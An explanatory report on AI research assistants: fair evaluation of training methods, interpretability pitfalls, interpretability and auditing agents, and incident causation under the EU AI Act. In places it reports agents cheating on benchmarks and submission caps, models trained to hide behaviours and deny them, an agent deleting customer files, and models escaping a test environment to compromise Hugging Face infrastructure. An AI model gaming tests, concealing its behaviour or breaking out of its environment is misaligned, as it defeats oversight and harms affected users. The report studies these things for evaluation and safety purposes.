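| Full method | 1,000 honest answers, half of them given under pressure | |
| Tuned rival | The best existing method, after as many tuning attempts as the new one had | Whether the new method is better than what the company could already do |
| Sham | 1,000 ordinary answers of the same length and format, to questions where honesty is not at issue | Whether the honesty training matters |
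| Ablation | 1,000 honest answers, none of them given under pressure | Whether the pressure matters |

Each group gets 16 fresh seeds, enough to detect a difference of 2 points if the standard deviation is 2. The company also scores the untrained model.

An assistant can easily neglect to tune existing methods as carefully as its own, because it has little reason to improve a method it is trying to beat. In the April study, two people tuned the existing methods for seven days and the agents then worked for 800 hours, so part of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 may come from unequal effort. The fairest comparison gives each method the same number of scored attempts, since each attempt is another chance to score well by luck.

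The sham serves as a placebo, much like a negative control. Suppose the average scores are 60 for the untrained model, 62.7 for the sham and 63.8 for the full method. With 16 seeds per group, the 95% interval for the difference between two trained groups is about ±1.4 points. The full method clearly raised the score, by 3.8 points over no training. But it beat the sham by only 1.1 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 2.5, so the company can't yet attribute the gain to honest examples, because most of it could have come from practice with the format.

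An ablation removes one ingredient and keeps the rest. Chen and colleagues did something similar for sycophancy by restricting what the agents could use. Agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, closed at most 6.0% of the gap, whatever data they used. The best result rose to 18.7% when agents could add a term that trains the model towards the output probabilities of a chosen teacher, often a version of itself, and to 26.4% with no restrictions. This suggests that the training objective matters more than the data. However, each figure comes from a single search, and the restrictions applied to the search, not to one finished method. To explain why its own method works, a company has to remove the ingredient from that method and retrain.

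Comparing the methods in an agent's log cannot replace an ablation. In the August study, more complex methods tended to score higher, but this does not show that complexity helps, because the agents proposed their complex methods later, when they had learned more from earlier results. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the association between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

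The held-out test should use a different kind of task from the benchmark, not just new questions. If the benchmark asks the model for statements under pressure, the held-out test could give the model a long task and check its report against the log of its actions. The company should also test for side effects such as refusing harmless requests, with enough questions to detect the smallest loss it cares about. A person should read the method's code too, because a held-out test can miss a shortcut. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that held-out test cases did little to improve the detection of cheating on programming problems, while a language model judge detected unambiguous cheating well.

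Finally, the company should fix the number of scored submissions in advance. Readers then know how many chances the assistant had to be lucky, but the cap does little to prevent cheating. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed the tricks only when it was extremely tight, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks. The final comparison therefore needs test data that somebody else holds and that the assistant's submissions have never been scored on. It should allow one submission for each trained model and no changes to the method afterwards.

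## Explaining a model's behaviour from its internals

Retraining a model without one part of a method can show that the part mattered, but not what changed inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain behaviour by examining the network, and AI research assistants now do some of this work. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, which dozens of layers update in turn. Attention heads copy information between words, and other components, called MLPs, transform the information at each word. Anyone who has the model can read or overwrite this activity. Reading it reveals only associations, and overwriting it can mislead for other reasons.

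### Reading, removing and copying

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the network's internal activity. If a probe on layer 20 can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, that layer contains information about harmfulness, but the network may not use it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing its output with zero or its average value. It shows whether a behaviour depends on that component when the rest of the network stays in place.

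In activation patching, researchers overwrite part of a model's activity in one run with activity saved from a run on a different input, then observe how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If the model refuses a harmless request after they copy in one component's activity from a harmful request, that activity was enough to cause a refusal in that setting.

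The three methods can give different results even in a tiny network. Suppose components A and B each switch on when a request is harmful, and the network refuses if either is on. Component C also switches on for harmful requests, but nothing in the network uses its output.

| Method | Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Does the component's activity reveal whether the request is harmful? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
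| Ablation on a harmful request | Does removing only this component stop the refusal? | No | No | No |
| Patching from a harmful request into a harmless one | Does this component's activity cause a refusal? | Yes | Yes | No |

The probe wrongly suggests that C matters, and ablating one component at a time wrongly suggests that A and B do not. The direction of patching matters too. Copying A's activity from a harmless request into a harmful one would change nothing, because B would still trigger the refusal.

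### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and so found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar false positives. It cites studies in which common methods, including probes and searches for circuits (groups of components that supposedly carry out a task), produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

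In one of its demonstrations, probes used the activity of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. They did much better than guessing on every layer. But their results on each layer were statistically indistinguishable from those of the same probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a probe can learn which patterns of activity go with words of praise.

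The test works for any method that gives a score. If k of B random networks score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

A second demonstration concerns the claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes were trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160m, a small model. Using only the model's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, the probes reached an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction. After layers with random weights had processed those representations, R² was still about 0.38. Probes on the real model's later layers did clearly better than probes on the random ones, so the real layers do add some information about location. But a researcher who compared the probes only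 with guessing would credit the layers with information that was mostly present in the initial representations.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Comparison with random networks does not solve non-identifiability, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers the deeper problem. Non-identifiability here means that several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence a method collects.

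A common causal test of a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. In the network with two detectors, the circuit with only A passes this test, and so do the circuits with only B and with both. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B.

A different intervention, switching on A or B separately during a harmless request, shows that the circuit contains both. Switching B on makes the network refuse, which would not happen if the circuit contained only A. Switching A on also causes a refusal, which rules out a circuit containing only B. We know which interventions to try in this example, but finding the right ones is an unsolved problem in large networks, where backup routes may operate only in some contexts.

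The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as an estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They would then report how well the best explanation fits, how much it varies between data sets and random seeds, and how it compares with alternatives such as a randomised network. If three circuits fit equally well, they would report all three.

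Some researchers object that a network implements one particular algorithm and the task is to find it. The paper argues that even then, the evidence has to distinguish that algorithm from the alternatives. This requirement exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can push a network into a state that it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural states, described by two numbers, all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Combining the first number from the state (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They found that three popular intervention methods produce such states in practice.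 Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a route that the network never normally uses, and that route may happen to produce the answer the researcher expected.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. In one task, the model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he", and a successful intervention makes it output "she" instead. One method searches for the pattern of activity that works best when patched. With most kinds of hidden pathway, 81% to 100% of this method's successes on the task came mainly through the hidden pathway. A researcher would have concluded that the model uses the pattern to represent gender.

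The problem may be rarer in ordinary models. Without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on later components being active outside their normal range. In a more constrained search in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task. The check can also miss pathways in which only the combination of values is unusual. When Liu and Chen tried it on the planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80% to 94% of those that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range.

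Another weakness of ablation is that other parts of the network may compensate for what was removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for many individual attention heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, though the repair was incomplete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this compensation by removing the main circuit and then looking for components that have become important.

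Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the other component was counteracting the first one all along, so nothing is repaired. In an invented example, one component adds 5 points to a refusal score and a later one always subtracts 60% of that, or 3 points. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2 points and the network seems to have repaired the other 3. They found that 68 of 81 patterns of activity in four models responded in proportion to the signal in this way. On either account, the small fall correctly measures the effect of removing the component but understates its direct contribution.

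### How well agents explain models

AI agents can now carry out this research with little help. *Mechanist* (2026), for example, describes a system that forms hypotheses and tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods. Only some evaluations of such agents included checking the explanations by intervention. None of the evaluations described here includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

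Agreement with published work is the weakest check on an agent's explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that people had already explained. The agent could run patching experiments, and another model judged whether its explanations matched the published ones. It did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked to answer in one step. Claude could also recite the components of at least one circuit, and their roles, without running any experiments.

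Haklay and colleagues then tried a check that doesn't rely on a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1 by how well it matched the results of these swaps. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07 on five tasks, compared with −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings. The experts' groupings scored only 0.02 to 0.21, so agreement with experts is a doubtful standard too.

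In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, HyVE, on 84 small artificial networks whose components had known roles, to avoid memorised answers. HyVE observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by ablation or patching. The researchers also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses for addition.

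| Model running HyVE | Type of role correct | Whole task described correctly | Code ran without error | Llama components described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

Gemini described the artificial tasks best but got seven of the ten Llama components wrong, often because it mistook activity that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

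Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, without HyVE's procedure. Claude Code described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did (77%), but it intervened in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it guessed from the examples without loading the network. A correct description is therefore poor evidence that an agent tested it.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) relied more on interventions in its evaluation. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activity into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. Ten agents searched 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represented a concept such as "Portuguese". Tan and colleagues then tested each chosen feature on new texts. They also added the feature to the network's activity to see whether the model produced more of the concept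 than it did when they added a random pattern of equal size.

The best agent scored 92.9 for telling the concept apart from similar material, close to the 98.9 of features that experts had chosen. For changing the model's output, the best score by an agent was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. Part of this gap may arise because Tan and colleagues graded the agents' choices by intervention, while the agents could only read features during their search, not try adding them, and so chose by association.

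Some agents also misread their own data. In the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 chose a feature that responded more strongly to its English test sentence (4.50) than to its Portuguese one (3.81), and adding that feature produced no Portuguese. On another task, the same model rejected a supposed "cat" feature after noticing that it also responded to "copycat" and "catalytic".

Auditing agents look for bad behaviour rather than mechanisms. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the network's internals. It used a second model to write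 many texts for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or changed internal activity helped with the easiest models but on average made results worse on the hardest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, likewise reports no clear gains for agents from activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

### Four checks on an explanation

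In a hypothetical example, an agent reports that a pattern of activity in layer 15 causes a model's refusals. A probe that reads the pattern separates harmful from harmless requests with 94% accuracy, and removing the pattern lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests from 90% to 50%.

The agent should first train the same probe on 20 copies of the network with random weights. Suppose these probes average 85% accuracy and the best reaches 89%. The real network's probe, at 94%, beats all 20, but probes on the untrained networks achieve, on average, 35 of its 44 points above guessing. This check can't test the fall in refusals, because a random network doesn't refuse anything.

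To test whether the fall in refusals is specific to the pattern it removed, the agent should use a negative control, removing an equal amount of activity in random patterns from the same layer. If refusals drop to about 50% again, the agent has only shown that damage to layer 15 disrupts the model. If they stay near 90%, the effect is specific to the original pattern. To test a claim about a whole component, the agent should compare it with randomly chosen components of the same size.

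Next, the explanation should predict the result of an untried intervention. Here it predicts that adding the pattern to harmless requests will make the model refuse them. The agent should write down how much it expects refusals to rise, and somebody else should choose at least one of the interventions. A useful second intervention is to remove both the pattern and any suspected backup, since any refusals that remain must have another cause.

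Finally, the agent should repeat the tests on new inputs without adjusting anything. The new requests should cover other kinds of harm, other wording and other languages, in case the pattern only tracks a few alarming words. In Tan and colleagues' study, the "Portuguese" features that three agents chose stayed inactive on an ordinary Portuguese sentence about rain but responded to an English warranty. Published findings can fail this check too. Haklay and colleagues tested an attention head that earlier researchers had described as attending to the previous word. On 150 new texts, the head attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time.

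### When a partial explanation is enough

Many researchers reply that an explanation can be useful without being complete or even unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees, arguing that the right explanation depends on its purpose. It adds that usefulness needs to be tested against a baseline, because a useless explanation can look useful by chance.

Sheshadri and colleagues give an example with such a baseline. One of their models was hostile to AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs just by chatting with it. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It used these features to decide what to ask about, and the model's answers then confirmed the suspicion, but the features did not explain how the model produced its opinions. Internal access was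 also not essential, since the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with the tool that had the model continue many pieces of text.

Repair can also succeed without a correct explanation, as it often did in ACED. If adding a pattern makes a model refuse harmful requests and does no damage elsewhere, a company can use it even if it works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen accept this when the claim is that a pattern is sufficient to control a behaviour.

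A partial explanation is more dangerous when somebody uses it to conclude that a behaviour is absent. Suppose a company knows only about detector A in the two-detector network, and treats a request as safe whenever A is off. This works as long as A and B always switch on together. If a new kind of request switches on only B, the network will still detect the harm and refuse the request, but the company's monitor will record it as safe.

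## Finding the cause of an incident

AI research assistants now help find the cause of incidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. They search the logs, name a faulty component and write the explanation.

### This event and events like it

In the earlier example of the deleted files, incomplete lists of the files in use might make deletions more common without having caused that particular deletion.

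The but-for test is the usual way to decide what caused a single event. Under this test, a factor caused the event if the event would not have happened without it. For example, if an agent deleted files after seeing an incomplete list but would have kept them after seeing a complete one, the incomplete list caused the deletion.

The but-for test fails when two causes were each sufficient. Suppose the agent also had an outdated rule to delete anything more than a year old, and the customer's files were two years old. If an engineer completed the list but kept the rule and reran the agent, it would still delete the files because of their age. If the engineer removed the rule but left the list incomplete, the agent would still delete them because they were missing from the list. The test therefore implies that neither fault caused the deletion, even though nothing else was wrong.

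Legal scholars deal with this by asking whether a factor was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. The incomplete list and the agent's instruction to delete unlisted files were enough together, but the instruction alone was not. The list therefore counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the rule. An investigator who suspects two sufficient causes should remove both, then restore each one alone.

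The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. The agent would not have deleted the files if the customer had never opened an account, so opening the account passes the test. Investigators usually look for causes that departed from normal operation or that somebody could have changed, a choice based on what is useful to know. They also need to define the outcome precisely. If the old rule would have deleted the files at midnight anyway, the incomplete list caused their deletion at five past two, but it did not cause them to be gone by the next morning.

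### The probability of causation

When nobody can rerun the event, investigators may have only general rates. In a hypothetical experiment, an agent does 1,000 tasks with incomplete lists and wrongly deletes files in 60 of them. With complete lists, it wrongly deletes files in 20 of the same tasks. The risk ratio (RR) is 6% / 2% = 3.

If the 20 deletions would have happened with either list, the incomplete lists account for the other 40 of the 60. For a deletion that followed an incomplete list, the probability that the list caused it is then 40 / 60, or 67%. In general,

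probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR.

A risk ratio of 2 corresponds to a 50% probability of causation, so some courts have treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for calling a cause more likely than not.

The formula depends on three assumptions. The first is that the risk ratio measures a causal effect. If the ratio came from a log in which incomplete lists were more common on old, unreliable servers, the servers could account for part of the ratio of 3.

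It also assumes that the factor never prevents the outcome. But an incomplete list might sometimes make the agent suspicious, so that it checks more carefully and keeps files it would otherwise have deleted. In the extreme case, incomplete lists prevented all 20 of the original deletions and caused all 60 of the new ones, and the probability of causation is 100%. The experiment can't distinguish this from the case where they prevented none, so without the assumption the probability could be anywhere from 67% to 100%. The formula then gives only a lower limit, so a low result, such as the 33% from a risk ratio of 1.5, doesn't rule out a suspected cause.

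Finally, the formula treats the incident as typical of the group, but details of the case can change the answer a great deal. If the log shows that the agent had decided to delete the files before it asked for the list, the list probably made no difference. If the agent deleted exactly the files missing from the list, 67% is too low.

### How well agents locate faults in software

The most detailed tests of AI investigators come from software operations. Large online services often consist of many small programs, known as microservices, that send requests to one another. A fault in one can slow down or break others, and the alarm may go off several steps from the source. The chain of steps from the fault to the symptom is called the propagation path.

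In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 diagnostic runs on 500 failures that researchers had deliberately caused in a train-booking system. They tested nine agent frameworks (software that organises how a model plans and uses tools) with Qwen3.5-plus, and also ran one of the nine, ThinkDepth.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could mark each explanation as well as the answer, because people had checked the path by which every failure spread through the system.

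| Framework and model | Named the faulty service | Score for services on the path, when correct | Score for links between them, when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen3.5-plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| OpenRCA, Qwen3.5-plus | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| mABC, Qwen3.5-plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |

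The last two columns cover only the runs that named the right service. An agent would score 0.67 for links if the true path had three links and it reported three, two of them correct. Changing the model from Qwen to Claude raised the share of correct answers by 10.8 percentage points but barely changed the quality of the paths. The agents were better at finding services that behaved abnormally than at working out which service had affected which.

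Most agents found the source less often when it was more steps away from the alarm. Claude Code with Qwen found it in 89.5% of cases when it was two steps away and in 57.1% when it was five steps away. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well at every distance. On average, agents took more steps in failed runs than in successful ones, so a long investigation isn't evidence of a sound one.

Lu and colleagues then examined every failed run of ThinkDepth.ai for mistakes in handling evidence. One run could contain several.

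| Mistake | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 failed runs | Qwen3.5-plus, 104 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Did not test a claimed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Did not compare with a healthy period before the incident | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Did not check the resources of a named component, such as its memory | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Did not check whether other services showed the same signal | 2.0% | 25.0% |
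| Did not look closely enough to find the failing part | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Did not check that the cause came before the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Misunderstood what a signal meant | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Blamed the service with the loudest signal | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Kept an early theory despite contrary evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Invented a kind of fault outside the permitted list | 82.0% | 20.2% |
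| Gave up on a source of evidence after an error or empty result | 0% | 12.5% |

A common mistake is for an agent to blame the service affected by a fault instead of the one that caused it. For example, if service A calls service B and waits for a slow reply, the log may record the delay under A, even though B caused it. Missing data can mislead in a similar way, because a crashed service stops reporting errors.

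The agents neglected timing in few of the failed runs. Timing is the one item on Hill's list that he and later epidemiologists tied to the order of events. The agents could query a normal and an abnormal period separately, which may have made the order easier to see than in a real incident. But in more than half of the failed Qwen runs, the agent never compared the two periods. Without that comparison, an agent can mistake a warning that appears every day for the cause of the failure.

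These percentages cover only failed runs, and they don't show that each mistake led to a wrong answer. But in a second set of failures, wrong diagnoses contained an average of 3.29 kinds of mistake, compared with 0.71 for correct ones. The average for correct diagnoses is above zero, so some agents reached the right answer despite a flawed investigation.

### Making agents check their evidence

Lu and colleagues tested whether preventing the mistakes would help. Their add-on, DiagGuard, has two parts, neither of which contains the answer. Before the agent's first query, one part shows it what data exist. The other gives the agent a list of checks before it starts and makes it compare its draft answer with the evidence before committing to an answer.

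DiagGuard raised accuracy in all fourteen combinations of framework, model and data set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Both extremes come from a set of only 57 incidents, where a gain of 3.5 points is two more correct diagnoses. The agent that gained 35.1 points had started at 3.5%. The most reliable estimate comes from a test on 400 incidents in another system, which the researchers ran five times with the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, and each of DiagGuard's two parts contributed about half of the gain.

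The agent with DiagGuard also used about 80% more text per incident, so extra effort might explain some of its improvement. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since the version with only the checks used the most text and improved the least.

On the 57 incidents, DiagGuard reduced the share of runs with an untested link from 57.3% to 44.7%. Misunderstood signals did not become less common (11.8% without DiagGuard and 13.6% with it, a difference that chance could explain). Reminding an agent to look at evidence apparently does little to help it interpret that evidence.

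Other studies also find that agents reach right answers with poor support. Lu and colleagues cite OpenRCA 2.0, a 2026 benchmark from a team that overlaps with theirs, in which agents named a correct source in 76.0% of cases but followed a verified path in only 61.5%. If both figures are shares of all cases, about a fifth of the correct answers lacked a verified path. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark of faults in data systems, calls such answers lucky guesses and scores whether an agent inspected the records its conclusion depends on. It notes that *AgentLens* also found lucky guesses among programming agents.

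*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate bad reasoning from the difficulty of searching huge logs. The researchers gave six open-source models a prepared list of alerts and a map of which components depended on which. The models could look up components and trace routes between them, but could not write code. For each of 48,000 simulated failures, a model had to rank possible causes and give the path by which each could have spread through the system. The researchers still found 16 common kinds of reasoning failure, some of which predicted whether the final answer would be right.

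Researchers disagree about how much freedom to give the agent. *EviRCA* (2026) uses an ordinary program to detect anomalies and extract evidence, and leaves only the last step of reasoning to the language model, on the grounds that open exploration of raw records is expensive and unstable. But in Lu and colleagues' comparison, the agents that could keep asking new questions did best, ahead of all five designs built specifically for diagnosis. An agent may do best with both a prepared overview and the freedom to explore, since one half of DiagGuard gives an agent both.

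None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and researchers had created most of the failures on purpose. Real incidents can have several causes at once, and agents handled such cases very badly in ACED's repair task.

### Finding the faulty step in an agent's own run

When an AI agent fails, the investigator has to find the step where the run went wrong. The visible error may come much later. An agent might assume a wrong value at step 4, use it in calculations at steps 9 and 15, and give the user a bad recommendation at step 20.

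Ordinary monitoring can miss such failures because the software may finish without an error message. The survey *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) divides agent failures into those within one agent and those between agents. Within one agent, the reasoning, actions, memory or security can fail. Between agents, the task may be unclear, the plan may divide the work badly, messages may be misleading, or the system may stop too early or never stop. An investigator can use these categories as a list of possible causes.

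*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user's complaint and works backwards. It labels each suspicious step by its role, such as introducing the error, passing it on, displaying it, or making a mistake that a later step corrected. It also considers actions that the agent should have taken but didn't, which a search through recorded steps would miss. It then proposes small repairs, and a language model judges whether each would have resolved the complaint.

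SIRCA located the faulty step more accurately than the best earlier method on both parts of Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs. The improvements were 36.59% and 13.51%. These are relative, so a rise from 20% to 27% accuracy would count as 35%.

SIRCA never reruns the agent, so an investigator can use it even when a replay is impossible. This also means that its repairs are untested, and the model only predicts that they would have worked. When a replay is possible, SIRCA's output is a good list of steps to change first.

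### What collections of incidents can show

Investigators also look for patterns across many incidents. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects public reports of harm involving AI. Such a collection doesn't show how many times people used each system without trouble. If one assistant has 40 reports and another has 10, the first may be more dangerous or may just have more users. The reports also depend on publicity, since an incident that no journalist or user writes about never enters the collection.

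Drug regulators have the same problem with reports of suspected side effects. They treat a pattern in the reports as a signal, a hypothesis that needs a proper test. One way to find signals is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular suspected side effect with the same share for all other drugs.

The same calculation works for AI. In an invented database, 30 of 200 reports about assistant X mention deleted files (15%), compared with 90 of 1,800 reports about other systems (5%), a ratio of 3. A common rule of thumb in drug safety requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test showing that chance is an unlikely explanation. The reports about assistant X meet all three conditions.

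That still doesn't show that X deletes files more often than other systems. X may be a coding agent, while many of the others are chatbots with no access to files. Publicity can also inflate the ratio. If a news story about X prompts another 20 people to report old deletions, the ratio rises from 3 to about 4.5 without any change in how X behaves.

Regulators follow up a signal by examining individual cases. They ask whether the problem began after the patient took the drug, whether it went away when the patient stopped taking it, and whether it returned if the patient took it again. They can then look for a group in which they know how many patients took the drug. For assistant X, the equivalent steps are to replay some of the reported runs and then use the company's own logs to compare X's deletions per thousand tasks with those of other agents that can delete files.

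Language models now help sort incident reports. The OECD uses them to pick out AI incidents from the news, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses one to label reports by risk type, cause and severity. The cause label is based on the report's account, which may be a journalist's guess.

The accuracy of such labels depends on the task. In Lu and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the purpose of 92,501 database queries, and human reviewers upheld 96% of a sample of 1,000 labels. The reviewers saw the model's label before deciding, which tends to increase agreement, and a database query is easier to interpret than a news story.

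Even 96% accuracy can produce misleading counts of rare events. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports describe an agent escaping its controls, and a model correctly labels 96% of those reports and 96% of the rest. It will find about 19 of the 20 escapes but also wrongly flag about 39 of the other 980 reports, so about two thirds of the reports it flags will be false positives. A person should therefore read every report in a rare category before anyone publishes a count.

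### Five outages in a week

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, the Associated Press reported that the cluster had drawn attention to AI. But the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

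A cluster of incidents is weak evidence of a common cause because independent events also bunch together. If major outages happened independently at an average of one a week (the true rate may be different), the chance of five or more in a given week would be about 0.4%, and the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 17%. People notice the unusual week and forget the ordinary ones. Once a cluster is in the news, journalists also report outages they would otherwise ignore.

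AI was indirectly linked to the outage, because organisations were hurrying to patch security flaws that AI had found, and a patch can itself break something. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. If that is right, AI may pass the but-for test for this outage, because perhaps nobody would have found the flaw that week without it. But "AI caused the outage" would lead many readers to imagine an AI attack or a malfunctioning model, either of which would need a quite different remedy from more careful patch testing.

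An AI research assistant given five news stories and asked to explain the wave of outages could easily write a convincing account with AI as the common cause. Before blaming a common cause, it would need to investigate each outage separately. To test whether patching causes outages, it could compare how often systems fail in the two days after a patch with how often they fail at other times. For this it would need organisations' own records of every patch, including the many that caused no trouble.

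### The causal standard in EU law

A company may have to report an incident before it knows the cause. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine, policing or hiring. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it has established "a causal link" between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due at most 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident.

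If somebody has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within ten days at the latest. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The law covers incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly". If a program misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it to choose the wrong treatment, the program is still part of the causal chain. Article 73 gives no numerical threshold for a reasonable likelihood. A probability of causation of 67% would seem to be enough. The formula often gives only a lower limit, so a provider would be unwise to treat a result of 33% as a reason not to report the incident.

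After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Even a small change to an AI agent's instructions could make the original failure impossible to reproduce.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. It opened a consultation on a draft that September, as announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the guidance explains how to assess causality between a system and an incident. The page still described the guidance as a draft after the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

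The amendments also affect when the duty begins. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date but delays the rules that define high-risk systems. Article 73 applies only to those systems, so it will have little effect until those rules apply. According to Latvijas Banka, they apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the same dates.

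Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, as act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told both the public and the AI Office. They argue that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require reports of future ones.

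### An incident procedure

A hypothetical investigation shows how a company could use an AI research assistant without relying on the assistant's first explanation. A storage company's AI agent has deleted 340 files that a customer was still using. The company first saves the logs, the model version, the agent's instructions and a copy of the files as they were. The assistant then writes a timeline and cites a record for each entry.

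| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 13:40 | An engineer installs a new version of the tool that lists files in use | Deployment log |
| 14:02 | The tool returns 1,000 file names | Tool log |
| 14:03 | The agent's software shortens its conversation history, and the instruction to ask before deleting disappears | Saved history |
| 14:05 | The agent deletes 340 files | Command log |
| 14:20 | The customer complains | Support ticket |

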